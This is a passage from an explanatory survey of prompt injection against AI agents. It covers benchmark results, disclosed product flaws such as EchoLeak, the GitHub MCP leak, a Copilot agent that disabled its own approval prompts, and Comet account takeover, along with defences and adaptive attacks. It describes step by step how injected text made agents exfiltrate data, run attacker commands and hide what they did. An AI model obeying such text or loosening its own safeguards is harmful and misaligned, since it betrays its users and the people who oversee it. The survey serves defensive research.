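They then moved the same text into the tool's description, which tells the model what the tool is for. The attack's success rate rose to between 18% and 41% against GPT-5.4, depending on the workplace, and to 74.6% against Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 54.9% to 6.8% against GPT-4.1. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 swapped places in the ranking. The averages hide large differences between models. For most models, testing only tool outputs missed little, and the large gaps came mainly from GPT-5.4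 and Gemini 3 Flash.

An attack success rate of zero can also result from an agent's reluctance to act on incomplete requests. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under AgentDojo's default instructions, but the agent often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers had to tell it that it had enough information to act before they could learn much about its resistance to attacks.

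AgentDojo's standard attack is more than two years old, and developers have had plenty of time to prepare for it. Debenedetti and colleagues expected this and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to rewrite the injected text repeatedly, guided only by how often each version succeeded. They found that fixed attacks often make defences look much better than they are. The rewritten attacks worked best when the user let the content the agent read determine its actions. Model developers have begun to test in a similar way. In the tests for *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a new agent model, Claude Opus 4.6 had up to six attempts to refine its attack in each of the 949 cases.

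Other tests also suggest that the low scores understate how vulnerable the models are. On *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a newer set of simulated environments, indirect attacks on agents doing legal work succeeded about 58% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 10% against Claude Opus 4.6. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 0.5% of the chats with Claude Opus 4.5 contained a successful attack, the lowest rate of any model. But participants kept trying and eventually achieved 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours tested.

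InjecAgent now seems to serve mainly as a test bed for new methods. *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (2026) used it to test an attack on two small open models, and the attack succeeded 49% and 40% of the time. These results are little evidence of how well the attack would work on leading models. Together with HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, the two benchmarks cover at most a quarter of the attack types in a grid that Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues present in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026).

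### INFUSE: longer tasks on a real command line

In *INFUSE*, published in October, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to reflect more closely how people use coding agents. AgentDojo gives the agent a separate tool for each job, such as sending an email. In INFUSE, the agent types commands into a real command line inside an isolated container, and can edit files, install packages or contact a server. The 40 tasks range from quick fixes to building and deploying software in several stages.

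The 56 attacks fall into five categories: stealing data, tampering with data, gaining extra privileges, disabling safeguards, and planting malicious software components. The attacker's text can appear in a file's name or contents, a configuration file, an archive, or the output of a command. In one example, the attacker uses a comment in a training script to instruct the agent to upload a private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines.

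INFUSE scores each run in two ways. A program checks the container for traces of the attack, such as a changed password file or a request to the attacker's server. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, also reads the record of the run and decides whether the injection influenced the agent's actions. Averaged over 19 models without added defences, the attack success rate was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the program. The judge's figure may be too low, because the judge tended to miss successful attacks in a sample of runs that people had labelled. Its agreement with those labels was only 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

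The rate by the judge's count was 12.6% for GPT-5.4, 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest rate, 41.9%, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 17.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, 3.2%, but only because many of its runs hit a spending limit before they finished.

No model refused outright in more than 1% of runs. GPT-5 often treated the injected instruction as a necessary step in its work and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. This is the "both tasks" outcome from the AgentDojo example, here with a fairly strong model doing realistic work.

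The rates in INFUSE apply to one simple harness, Mini-SWE-Agent. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded there and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some would probably have failed on a second try in Mini-SWE-Agent too, since the researchers had picked only successes, but the drop is large enough that the harness probably matters a good deal.

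## 2025: prompt injection flaws in widely used products

AgentDojo and InjecAgent tested agents on invented inboxes and bank accounts. In 2025, researchers carried out similar attacks on products that people were using at work, and vendors began to treat the flaws as ordinary security vulnerabilities. Two of the year's best-known flaws, in Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, received severity scores on a scale of 0 to 10 and numbers in the CVE catalogue, a public register of software vulnerabilities. Two others, in GitHub's MCP server and the Comet browser, received neither.

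### EchoLeak: stealing company data with an email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's own material. For each question it searches the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, then puts the relevant passages into the model's input. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can email someone who does. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explained how Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, used this to steal data:

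1. The attacker emails instructions to an employee.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work, and the search retrieves the email along with internal documents. The attacker can't know the question in advance, so Aim Labs wrote a long email that touched on many common topics.
3. The model follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
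4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server.

Researchers had used the same image technique against Bing Chat and Writer in 2023, and Microsoft had defences against it. A classifier looked for injections in incoming text, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule allowed images only from approved sites. Aim Labs got past all three. It worded the email like a message to a human colleague, used kinds of link that the filter missed, and sent the image request through an approved Microsoft service that could pass requests on to other sites. The instructions also stopped Copilot from citing the email as a source, so the employee was unlikely to notice anything.

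The attack could reach anything in the model's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved with the user's access rights. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) lists two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft assumed that the harm spreads beyond Copilot itself and includes some damage to integrity, while the database's score is based on neither assumption.

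Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public sources, says Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything. Copilot now strips incoming outside content of the kinds of links and images that Aim Labs used, and Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from some answers.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first "zero-click" vulnerability in a major AI application, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on or open anything, though they still have to use Copilot. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions seem fair. In most of the earlier attacks, users had to point the chatbot at the malicious page themselves, or the attacker could extract only very limited data.

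### The GitHub MCP demonstration

GitHub is a site where developers store code in public or private repositories. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to external tools and data. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read and change the repositories its user can access.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to look at the open issues in the public repository. Anyone can file an issue, usually a bug report or a suggestion, and one of these contained the attacker's text. The agent read it, opened the private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public one. Anyone could then read about the user's private projects, salary and plan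 to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks the user to approve individual tool calls by default. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the attack by checking each action, but the researchers suspect that many choose "always allow" instead.

Invariant Labs called the vulnerability critical but didn't give it a score. They said GitHub couldn't fix it alone because the server's code was working as intended. The vulnerability came from letting one agent read strangers' text and private repositories in the same session. Invariant Labs recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need and adding a rule that limits each session to one repository. The company sells software that enforces such rules, but this rule is simple and doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

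In August 2025, GitHub introduced a check that blocks credentials in tool calls involving public repositories, and in December it began removing hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. Neither measure would have stopped the earlier demonstration, because the leaked salary wasn't a credential and the attacker's issue was written in visible text.

The December update also added an optional "lockdown mode", which withholds text written by people who don't have permission to change the repository. This probably would have stopped the attack if the user had turned it on. But it also withholds bug reports from strangers, which are much of the reason for having public issues. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* has since described a flaw in lockdown mode, in which the server could apply one user's access rights to another user's session and let untrusted text through.

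### CVE-2025-53773: an agent that switched off its own approvals

GitHub Copilot, a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot, has an agent mode in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. In this mode, it can edit files and run commands on the developer's computer. It normally asks for approval before running a command, but Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, noticed that it could change project files without asking and that it saved the changes immediately. One of those files held the project's settings, including an experimental setting that turned off all approvals.

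In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a developer used Copilot's chat to work with a source code file that contained the injected instruction, which could also have been in a web page, a GitHub issue or a tool's output. Copilot changed the setting, which took effect immediately, and then ran a command the attacker had chosen. In the basic demonstration, the command only opened the calculator. In another, Copilot downloaded malware and connected the computer to a remote server that could send it further commands.

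This is remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code of their choosing on someone else's computer. The official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), gives it a severity score of 7.8 (high). The record lists the affected product as Visual Studio 2022, but Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a separate Microsoft program.

This flaw lets an attacker take over a computer, yet it scores lower than EchoLeak, which leaks data from Copilot, because the score reflects how an attacker gets in as well as the damage. Microsoft classified this flaw as local and requiring some user action, and EchoLeak as exploitable over a network with no user action. In both cases, though, someone had to ask the assistant for something. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which outcome is worse.

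Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it, and two other researchers had also found it. The August security update fixed it. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces a November social media post by someone who claimed to have bypassed this fix, prompting a second one under a new CVE number.

GitHub had meanwhile been testing the same agent mode, and its *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes two attacks in which the developer only asked about a GitHub issue. The agent read the developer's GitHub access token from a local file and sent it to an outside website without asking for approval. Because edits were saved immediately, a third attack could run a program, much as Rehberger's did. GitHub and the VS Code team responded by requiring approval before the agent opens an unfamiliar web address and by preventing it from editing files outside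 the project. The restriction on editing wouldn't have stopped Rehberger's attack on its own, because his settings file was inside the project. A further change, which required approval for edits to sensitive files such as settings, was then available only in the preview version of VS Code.

### Comet and the one-time login code

Comet is a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its assistant can read pages, open new ones and act in any account where the user is logged in. Perplexity knew before launch that this was risky, and it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the browser in April 2025. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that when a user asked for a summary of a malicious page, the page could get the assistant to copy the user's emails from Gmail and send them to the attacker. Perplexity's security lead said the firm's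 work helped close these gaps before launch.

In July, Brave, which makes a competing browser, found a similar weakness in Comet. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a user who clicks a button to summarise a Reddit post. One of the comments contains the attacker's text behind a spoiler tag, which hides it until a reader clicks. The assistant reads the comment anyway and does the following:

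1. It finds the user's email address on their Perplexity account page.
2. It starts a new login to Perplexity with that address, so Perplexity emails the user a one-time code.
3. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
4. It posts the address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker could then use the code to take over the account. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's data, but this protection didn't stop the attack because the assistant moved between sites with the user's privileges.

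Brave reported the flaw on 25 July without a severity score. Perplexity made a first repair two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested a further repair had worked. Brave published its findings a week later, then added an update saying Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. Perplexity's head of communications, quoted in PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, said the vulnerability was fixed.

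Both statements could be true if Perplexity had blocked the reported attack but not similar ones. In October, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Comet also followed instructions in nearly invisible text when a user took a screenshot of a page and asked about it. Attackers could hijack another browser, Fellou, when a user merely asked it to visit a page. There is little reason to doubt the finding, because a firm that Perplexity was paying had found the same type of weakness, although Brave was developing a similar assistant and has a commercial interest in finding faults with its competitors.

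### The lethal trifecta

In June, Willison (2025) argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that many of these attacks depend on the same three conditions: the system has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content, and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. Willison listed 14 earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route data could leave by.

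Three of the four cases meet all of these conditions:

| Case | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Company email, files and chats | Email from an outsider | Image loaded by the browser |
| GitHub MCP | Private repositories | Issue in a public repository | Public pull request |
| Comet | Gmail and Perplexity account | Reddit comment | Reply on Reddit |
| CVE-2025-53773 | Not needed | Source code file | Not needed |

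The GitHub MCP demonstration is the best example, since a single server provided all three. Willison was particularly worried about MCP because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources. A vendor that blocks a way for data to leave its own product still can't control what else a user connects to it.

EchoLeak also fits the trifecta, but mostly in hindsight. Copilot had no tool for sending email, and Microsoft had tried to block outside links and images, so someone checking the product against Willison's list in 2024 might well have decided that it couldn't send data out. The trifecta is only useful as a test if people can find every route by which data can leave, and Aim Labs found this one only after searching through the approved sites.

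In the Comet case, the trifecta explains how the code leaked. It is less helpful for judging what was at stake. The code didn't exist until the agent requested it, so an earlier list of the private data in the user's mailbox would not have included it. The leak was also only the first step, since the attacker wanted the account that the code would open.

The attack in CVE-2025-53773 needed untrusted text and an agent that could loosen its own restrictions, but not the full trifecta. A command could have wiped out the developer's work even on a computer with no private files and no way to send data to the attacker. The two token thefts that GitHub found in the same product do fit the trifecta, so a product can be exposed to both kinds of attack.

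Other harms also fall outside the trifecta. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Perplexity's response to questions from NIST, gives the example of an agent that buys from one vendor when another offers the same quality for less. An injected instruction on a shopping page could cause this without revealing any secrets. Willison presented the trifecta as a warning about data theft, and it is best understood that way.

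The label works well as a warning, and it led Willison to advise users to avoid combining all three. This advice is hard to follow because an assistant that reads and sends email has private messages, text from strangers and a way to send things out, and most of its value comes from having them together. The label is still useful. In late 2025, Willison applied it to Google's coding tool Antigravity, after the company PromptArmor showed that a malicious web page could make the tool collect a developer's credentials and send them to an outside site.

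### From wrong answers to wrong actions

In most of the Bing Chat demonstrations of 2023, the chatbot told the user something false or tried to talk them into something. In the four cases from 2025, the user's request was still harmless, but the software's actions caused the damage. GitHub drew the same distinction for VS Code, where an injected instruction could produce a wrong answer or make the model secretly perform sensitive actions through tool calls.

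Researchers had expected such flaws. Greshake and colleagues got a mock assistant to forward an injection by email in 2023, and InjecAgent counted harmful tool calls in 2024. The 2025 disclosures showed that the same kind of attack worked on finished products despite their defences. Vendors responded with standard software security practices, such as CVE numbers and scheduled patches. The records for EchoLeak and the GitHub Copilot flaw classify them under general injection categories that also apply to ordinary software. In October, another flaw that could leak information from Copilot also received a score of 9.3, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025).

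The repairs also changed. GitHub wrote that VS Code can't control whether a model confuses data with instructions, partly because users can choose among many models. In its tests, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could all be misled. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist, but it could still be tricked reliably. GitHub therefore focused on limiting what the agent could do without asking, which reduces the damage when a model is fooled. But this relies on people reading the approval requests, and Invariant Labs had already found reason to doubt that they do.

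Browser makers drew similar conclusions. Brave recommended keeping agentic browsing separate from regular browsing and asking the user before any sensitive action. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser. Perplexity built a detector for malicious pages. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, the company also argued that benchmarks such as AgentDojo were too simple, because real web pages are cluttered and give attackers more places to hide instructions.

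### Demonstrations and known abuse

All four cases were demonstrations by researchers, who reported no victims. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and say that people had mostly considered such attacks theoretical, with no confirmed breaches. EchoLeak was a working attack on a real product, but it wasn't a confirmed breach either, and Microsoft said that no customers were affected.

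In the official records, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also listed exploitation as "none" for both of the flaws with CVE numbers, but these entries are weaker evidence than they look. CISA made them three days after the EchoLeak record was published and one day after the GitHub Copilot record was, too early to cover attacks on people who were slow to update. This hardly matters for EchoLeak, because Microsoft had already repaired its servers. It matters more for the GitHub Copilot flaw, because VS Code and Visual Studio run on developers' own computers, where an old version can remain in use for months.

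The lack of reported victims is also weaker evidence that there were none when an attack is hard to notice. EchoLeak left the user with an ordinary answer and perhaps a broken image, so a victim might never have known. The GitHub MCP and Comet attacks, as demonstrated, left the stolen data in a public pull request or a Reddit reply, where the victim or anyone else could have found it.

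## 2025 to 2026: defences and how they held up under testing

Vendors repaired the 2025 flaws one product at a time, often by closing the route a particular attack had used. Researchers also worked on defences for LLM applications in general. Wang and colleagues collected 41 papers on such defences, published up to October 2025, and sorted them by where the defence acts. In 18 papers it acts on the text going into or out of the model, as detectors do. In seven it acts on the model itself, as the training method Meta-SecAlign does, and in 16 it acts on the agent's actions, as the system CaMeL does by limiting them.

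### Meta-SecAlign: training a model to ignore instructions in data

Role labels mark which text comes from the user and which from a tool, but models give these labels too little weight. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, add a separate role for untrusted data and train an existing model to respect it:

1. They take an ordinary task from a general dataset. In one example, the instruction asks for a recipe for whatever dish the data names, and the data is "omelette".
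2. They insert the instruction from an unrelated task into the data, here a question about the origins of yoga.
3. The original model answers the clean task and the inserted question separately, which gives one good answer (a recipe) and one bad answer (a history of yoga).
4. They train the model to prefer the good answer when it sees the task and the inserted question together.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

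*L* = −log σ(β [log(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))])

Here *x* is the input with the injection, *y*⁺ is the good answer and *y*⁻ is the bad one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the recipe and halves that of the yoga answer, with β = 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

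An earlier method, SecAlign, mostly put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the defended model sometimes returned nothing. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning. The table gives results in per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

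| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on AgentDojo, no attack | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| Attack success on AgentDojo | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Attack success on InjecAgent | 53.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Success of an adaptive attack on a text benchmark | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

SecAlign's zero attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence of security, because its agent could hardly complete any tasks. The rise in utility under Meta-SecAlign is specific to this Llama model, which had often failed to make a usable tool call or had got stuck in loops. On three other models, utility fell by one or two percentage points.

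A model trained this way runs as fast as before. But the training requires access to the model's weights, so a company that uses a closed model has to rely on the vendor for it. The method also depends on the application labelling every input correctly, and it doesn't cover malicious users or cases where the agent has to work out which source to obey. Chen and colleagues write that prompt injection "is not solved", and the last row of the table supports this.

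### Detecting injected text

A detector is a separate program that inspects text before the model acts on it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how several widely used detectors work. Developers train a small language model on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks until it can classify new text as safe or unsafe. The detector then checks the main model's input or output. If it flags something, the software blocks the response and shows a standard refusal instead.

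A detector is easy to add to an existing product without changing the main model. Small detectors are also fast, but those that use a full LLM as the judge need an extra model call for each check.

False alarms may be the larger problem with detectors. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector flags 1% of clean documents. In a million documents, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch at most 100 attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences they tested, which leaves little room to make detectors stricter.

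Detectors have most trouble with injections worded like ordinary business, which is how Aim Labs got EchoLeak past Microsoft's classifier.

MELON detects prompt injection from the agent's behaviour. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the tool results. If the agent makes one of the same tool calls anyway, the tool results probably caused it, and MELON flags the call. The second run roughly doubles the computation.

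### CaMeL: limiting what untrusted data can cause

CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning) assumes that a model reading untrusted text may be fooled. Its creators, who include two of AgentDojo's, therefore keep that model away from decisions about which tools to use. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, describes the parts of the system. If a user asks for a summary of a supplier's report and wants it emailed to a colleague, Ana, they would work together as follows:

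1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the report, summarise it, send the summary to Ana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step requires reading the report, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. It stores the summary that comes back as a value, and the planning model takes no instructions from it.
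4. Every value carries a tag recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

If the report contains an instruction to email the company's files to a stranger, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only return text, and the plan doesn't change.

Willison proposed separating the two models. On its own, the separation protects the plan but not the data it uses. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to the address given in the report, anyone able to edit the report could choose the recipient. The tags let the policy block private material from being sent to anyone who isn't among its permitted readers.

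CaMeL works with closed models because it changes only the software around them. But it needs two models, an interpreter and policies that someone has to write. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for using it in companies, points out that even restricted Python is hard to analyse before it runs, which weakens the guarantees about where information can go.

CaMeL's tags track where a value came from and who may read it, but not whether it is true, so an injected instruction could still make the summary false. CaMeL also can't follow instructions in a document when the user wants it to, because the planner never reads the document. Wang and colleagues place it among the 34 of 41 defences that can't handle tasks in which the agent's next action depends on what it reads.

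A simpler way to limit the damage is to keep credentials where the model can't read them, though this doesn't protect the other data an agent handles.

### What defences cost in AgentPI

To measure these trade-offs, Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark in which the agent must act on what it reads, for example by choosing between two actions based on a tool's result. They ran eight defences on GPT-4o-mini. The table gives each defence's running time and input tokens as a percentage of the undefended agent's.

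| Defence | What it does | Time | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after the tool result | 105 | 107 |
| Delimiters | Marks where the untrusted text begins and ends | 94 | 97 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords text to disrupt injections | 97 | 101 |
| Instruction | Adds a warning to the prompt | 95 | 103 |
| Tool filter | Restricts the tools available for the task | 84 | 77 |
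| Task Shield | Checks each action against the user's request | 311 | 178 |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares tool calls | 192 | 213 |
| Progent | Allows only tool calls that fit a written policy | 79 | 104 |

None of the eight defences combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Wang and colleagues count a defence as trustworthy if it is secure and people can see why it allowed or blocked an action. The four that only alter the prompt added almost no overhead but gave little protection. With Task Shield, the agent took three times as long as it did undefended. Progent looks fast only because it refused so much so early, and its agent completed less than 30% of the tasks when there was no attack.

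Progent and MELON almost eliminated attacks that pushed the agent to use the wrong tool. But they did little against attacks that left the choice of tool unchanged and altered something else. Such an attack might change a fact that a decision depended on, or the account number in a payment, which a check on whether the agent may make payments can't catch.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might lose less utility under the same rules. AgentPI's experiments also left out SecAlign and CaMeL, so they don't show that the three qualities are incompatible in principle.

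### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Most of these defences had looked good when their creators tested them. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that the tests had been too easy. Creators typically used a fixed set of old attacks, or automated ones that took no account of the defence. The team instead attacked 12 published defences adaptively. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the 12 were defences against jailbreaks only. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

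| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded about 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and as little as 1% against the two defences that alter the prompt. The rates in the table come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which defence is best.

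The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. In a set of cases that both the participants and an automated attack tried, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. A defence that withstands automated testing may therefore still fail against human attackers.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a strong attacker with plenty of computing power. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually can't see how it responds or retry thousands of times, but many attackers could buy the same product and practise on their own copy. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. CaMeL was not among the 12 defences they tested.

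### A competition with 271,588 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Dziemian and colleagues, describes another large public test, which covered models without added filters. The security company Gray Swan held it as a competition with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes, offering $40,000 in prizes. In total, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models.

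The organisers wrote 41 scenarios for agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In each, a participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment. To win, the participant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action with no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, the participant had to make the agent mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and a model judged the reply.

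Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude and GPT models generally resisted attacks better than open models, including a SecAlign model from Meta.

These rates could overstate or understate the real risk. Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for, and real attackers usually have neither advantage. But an attack that triggered the harmful action still counted as a failure if it left a trace in the reply. Counting those attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, roughly twice its official rate.

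Participants kept finding successful attacks on every model at a fairly steady pace, so they weren't running out of ideas. The organisers later reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models and two new ones. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while attacks that had beaten the weakest models almost never worked on Opus 4.5.

More capable models were no longer easier to hijack, as they had been in the studies of 2022 to 2024. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against models that scored higher on a hard science test (a correlation of −0.31), although with so few models this could be chance. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than the model's general ability.

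### What the developers report

AI developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The tests differ between developers, so the figures are best for comparing models from the same developer.

In its card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. On a broader Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called the model its most robust yet on an outside benchmark for indirect injection.

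OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a flagship model (Sol), a cheaper one (Terra) and a fast one (Luna). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from an August update, in which Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, all written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models. Indirect attacks succeeded far more often, at 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol did worst, though the differences are small. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the card for OpenAI's next flagship, reports that Astra resists injections better than Sol.

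Google's claims show why outside tests are useful. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date. This may well have been true, but Gemini 2.5 Pro then had the worst result of the 13 models in the competition. The rerun attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

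### What a 1% success rate means

An attacker who fails once can usually try again at little cost. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each prompt injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts and over 99% after 500. At 0.1% per attempt, it is still about 10% after 100 attempts.

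Real attack attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks on Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would rise to about 38% after 10 and 99% after 100. The actual rates are lower probably because some situations are much harder to exploit than others, so repeated failures suggest that the next attempt will fail too. In the extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could mean that attacks always succeed in one situation in 100 and never in the other 99. A hundred attempts in a randomly chosen situation would then still have only a 1% chance of any succeeding.

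Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. A person who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, and an attack that has worked once is likely to work again. In the competition's reruns, attacks that had worked against a Claude or GPT model succeeded again on the same model at least half the time. An attacker could privately search for an attack that works, then send it to thousands of people who use the same assistant.

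### Whether the flaw is permanent

David C of the NCSC thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and OpenAI admitted the same in December 2025. Yet The Decoder reasonably asked in its headline about Opus 5 whether prompt injection in browsers had been solved, and attack success rates have also fallen at Google.

The falling rates are evidence of progress, but they come from finite tests. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. They aren't a random sample, because attackers look for whatever the tests missed. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also shown attack success rates close to zero in earlier tests.

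Pessimists argue that because models have no boundary between instructions and data, someone may find an input that a model's training didn't prepare it for. Better training makes such inputs rarer and harder to find, perhaps enough to deter most attackers, but it can't rule them out. CaMeL can block some actions even when a model is fooled, but it also prevents some tasks that many users want done.

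The acceptable attack success rate depends on what the agent can do. A 2% chance of success after 15 attempts is probably acceptable for an agent that only summarises public web pages, but it is far too high for one that can make payments without asking.

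## 2026: how agents are made to give up credentials

The harm a hijacked agent can do depends largely on the credentials it can use. An agent that reports on a company's sales needs a key to the sales database, and one that books travel needs access to someone's account. In 2026, researchers studied how such credentials leak and whether an agent can do its work without holding them.

### Where the credentials are

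An agent's credentials can be in several places, and an injected instruction needs a different kind of tool to reach each of them.

| Place | What is there | What the attacker needs the agent to have |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | API keys, database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines | A tool that reads files or runs commands |
| Environment variables | Keys passed to a program when it starts | A tool that runs commands, or a program that prints its settings |
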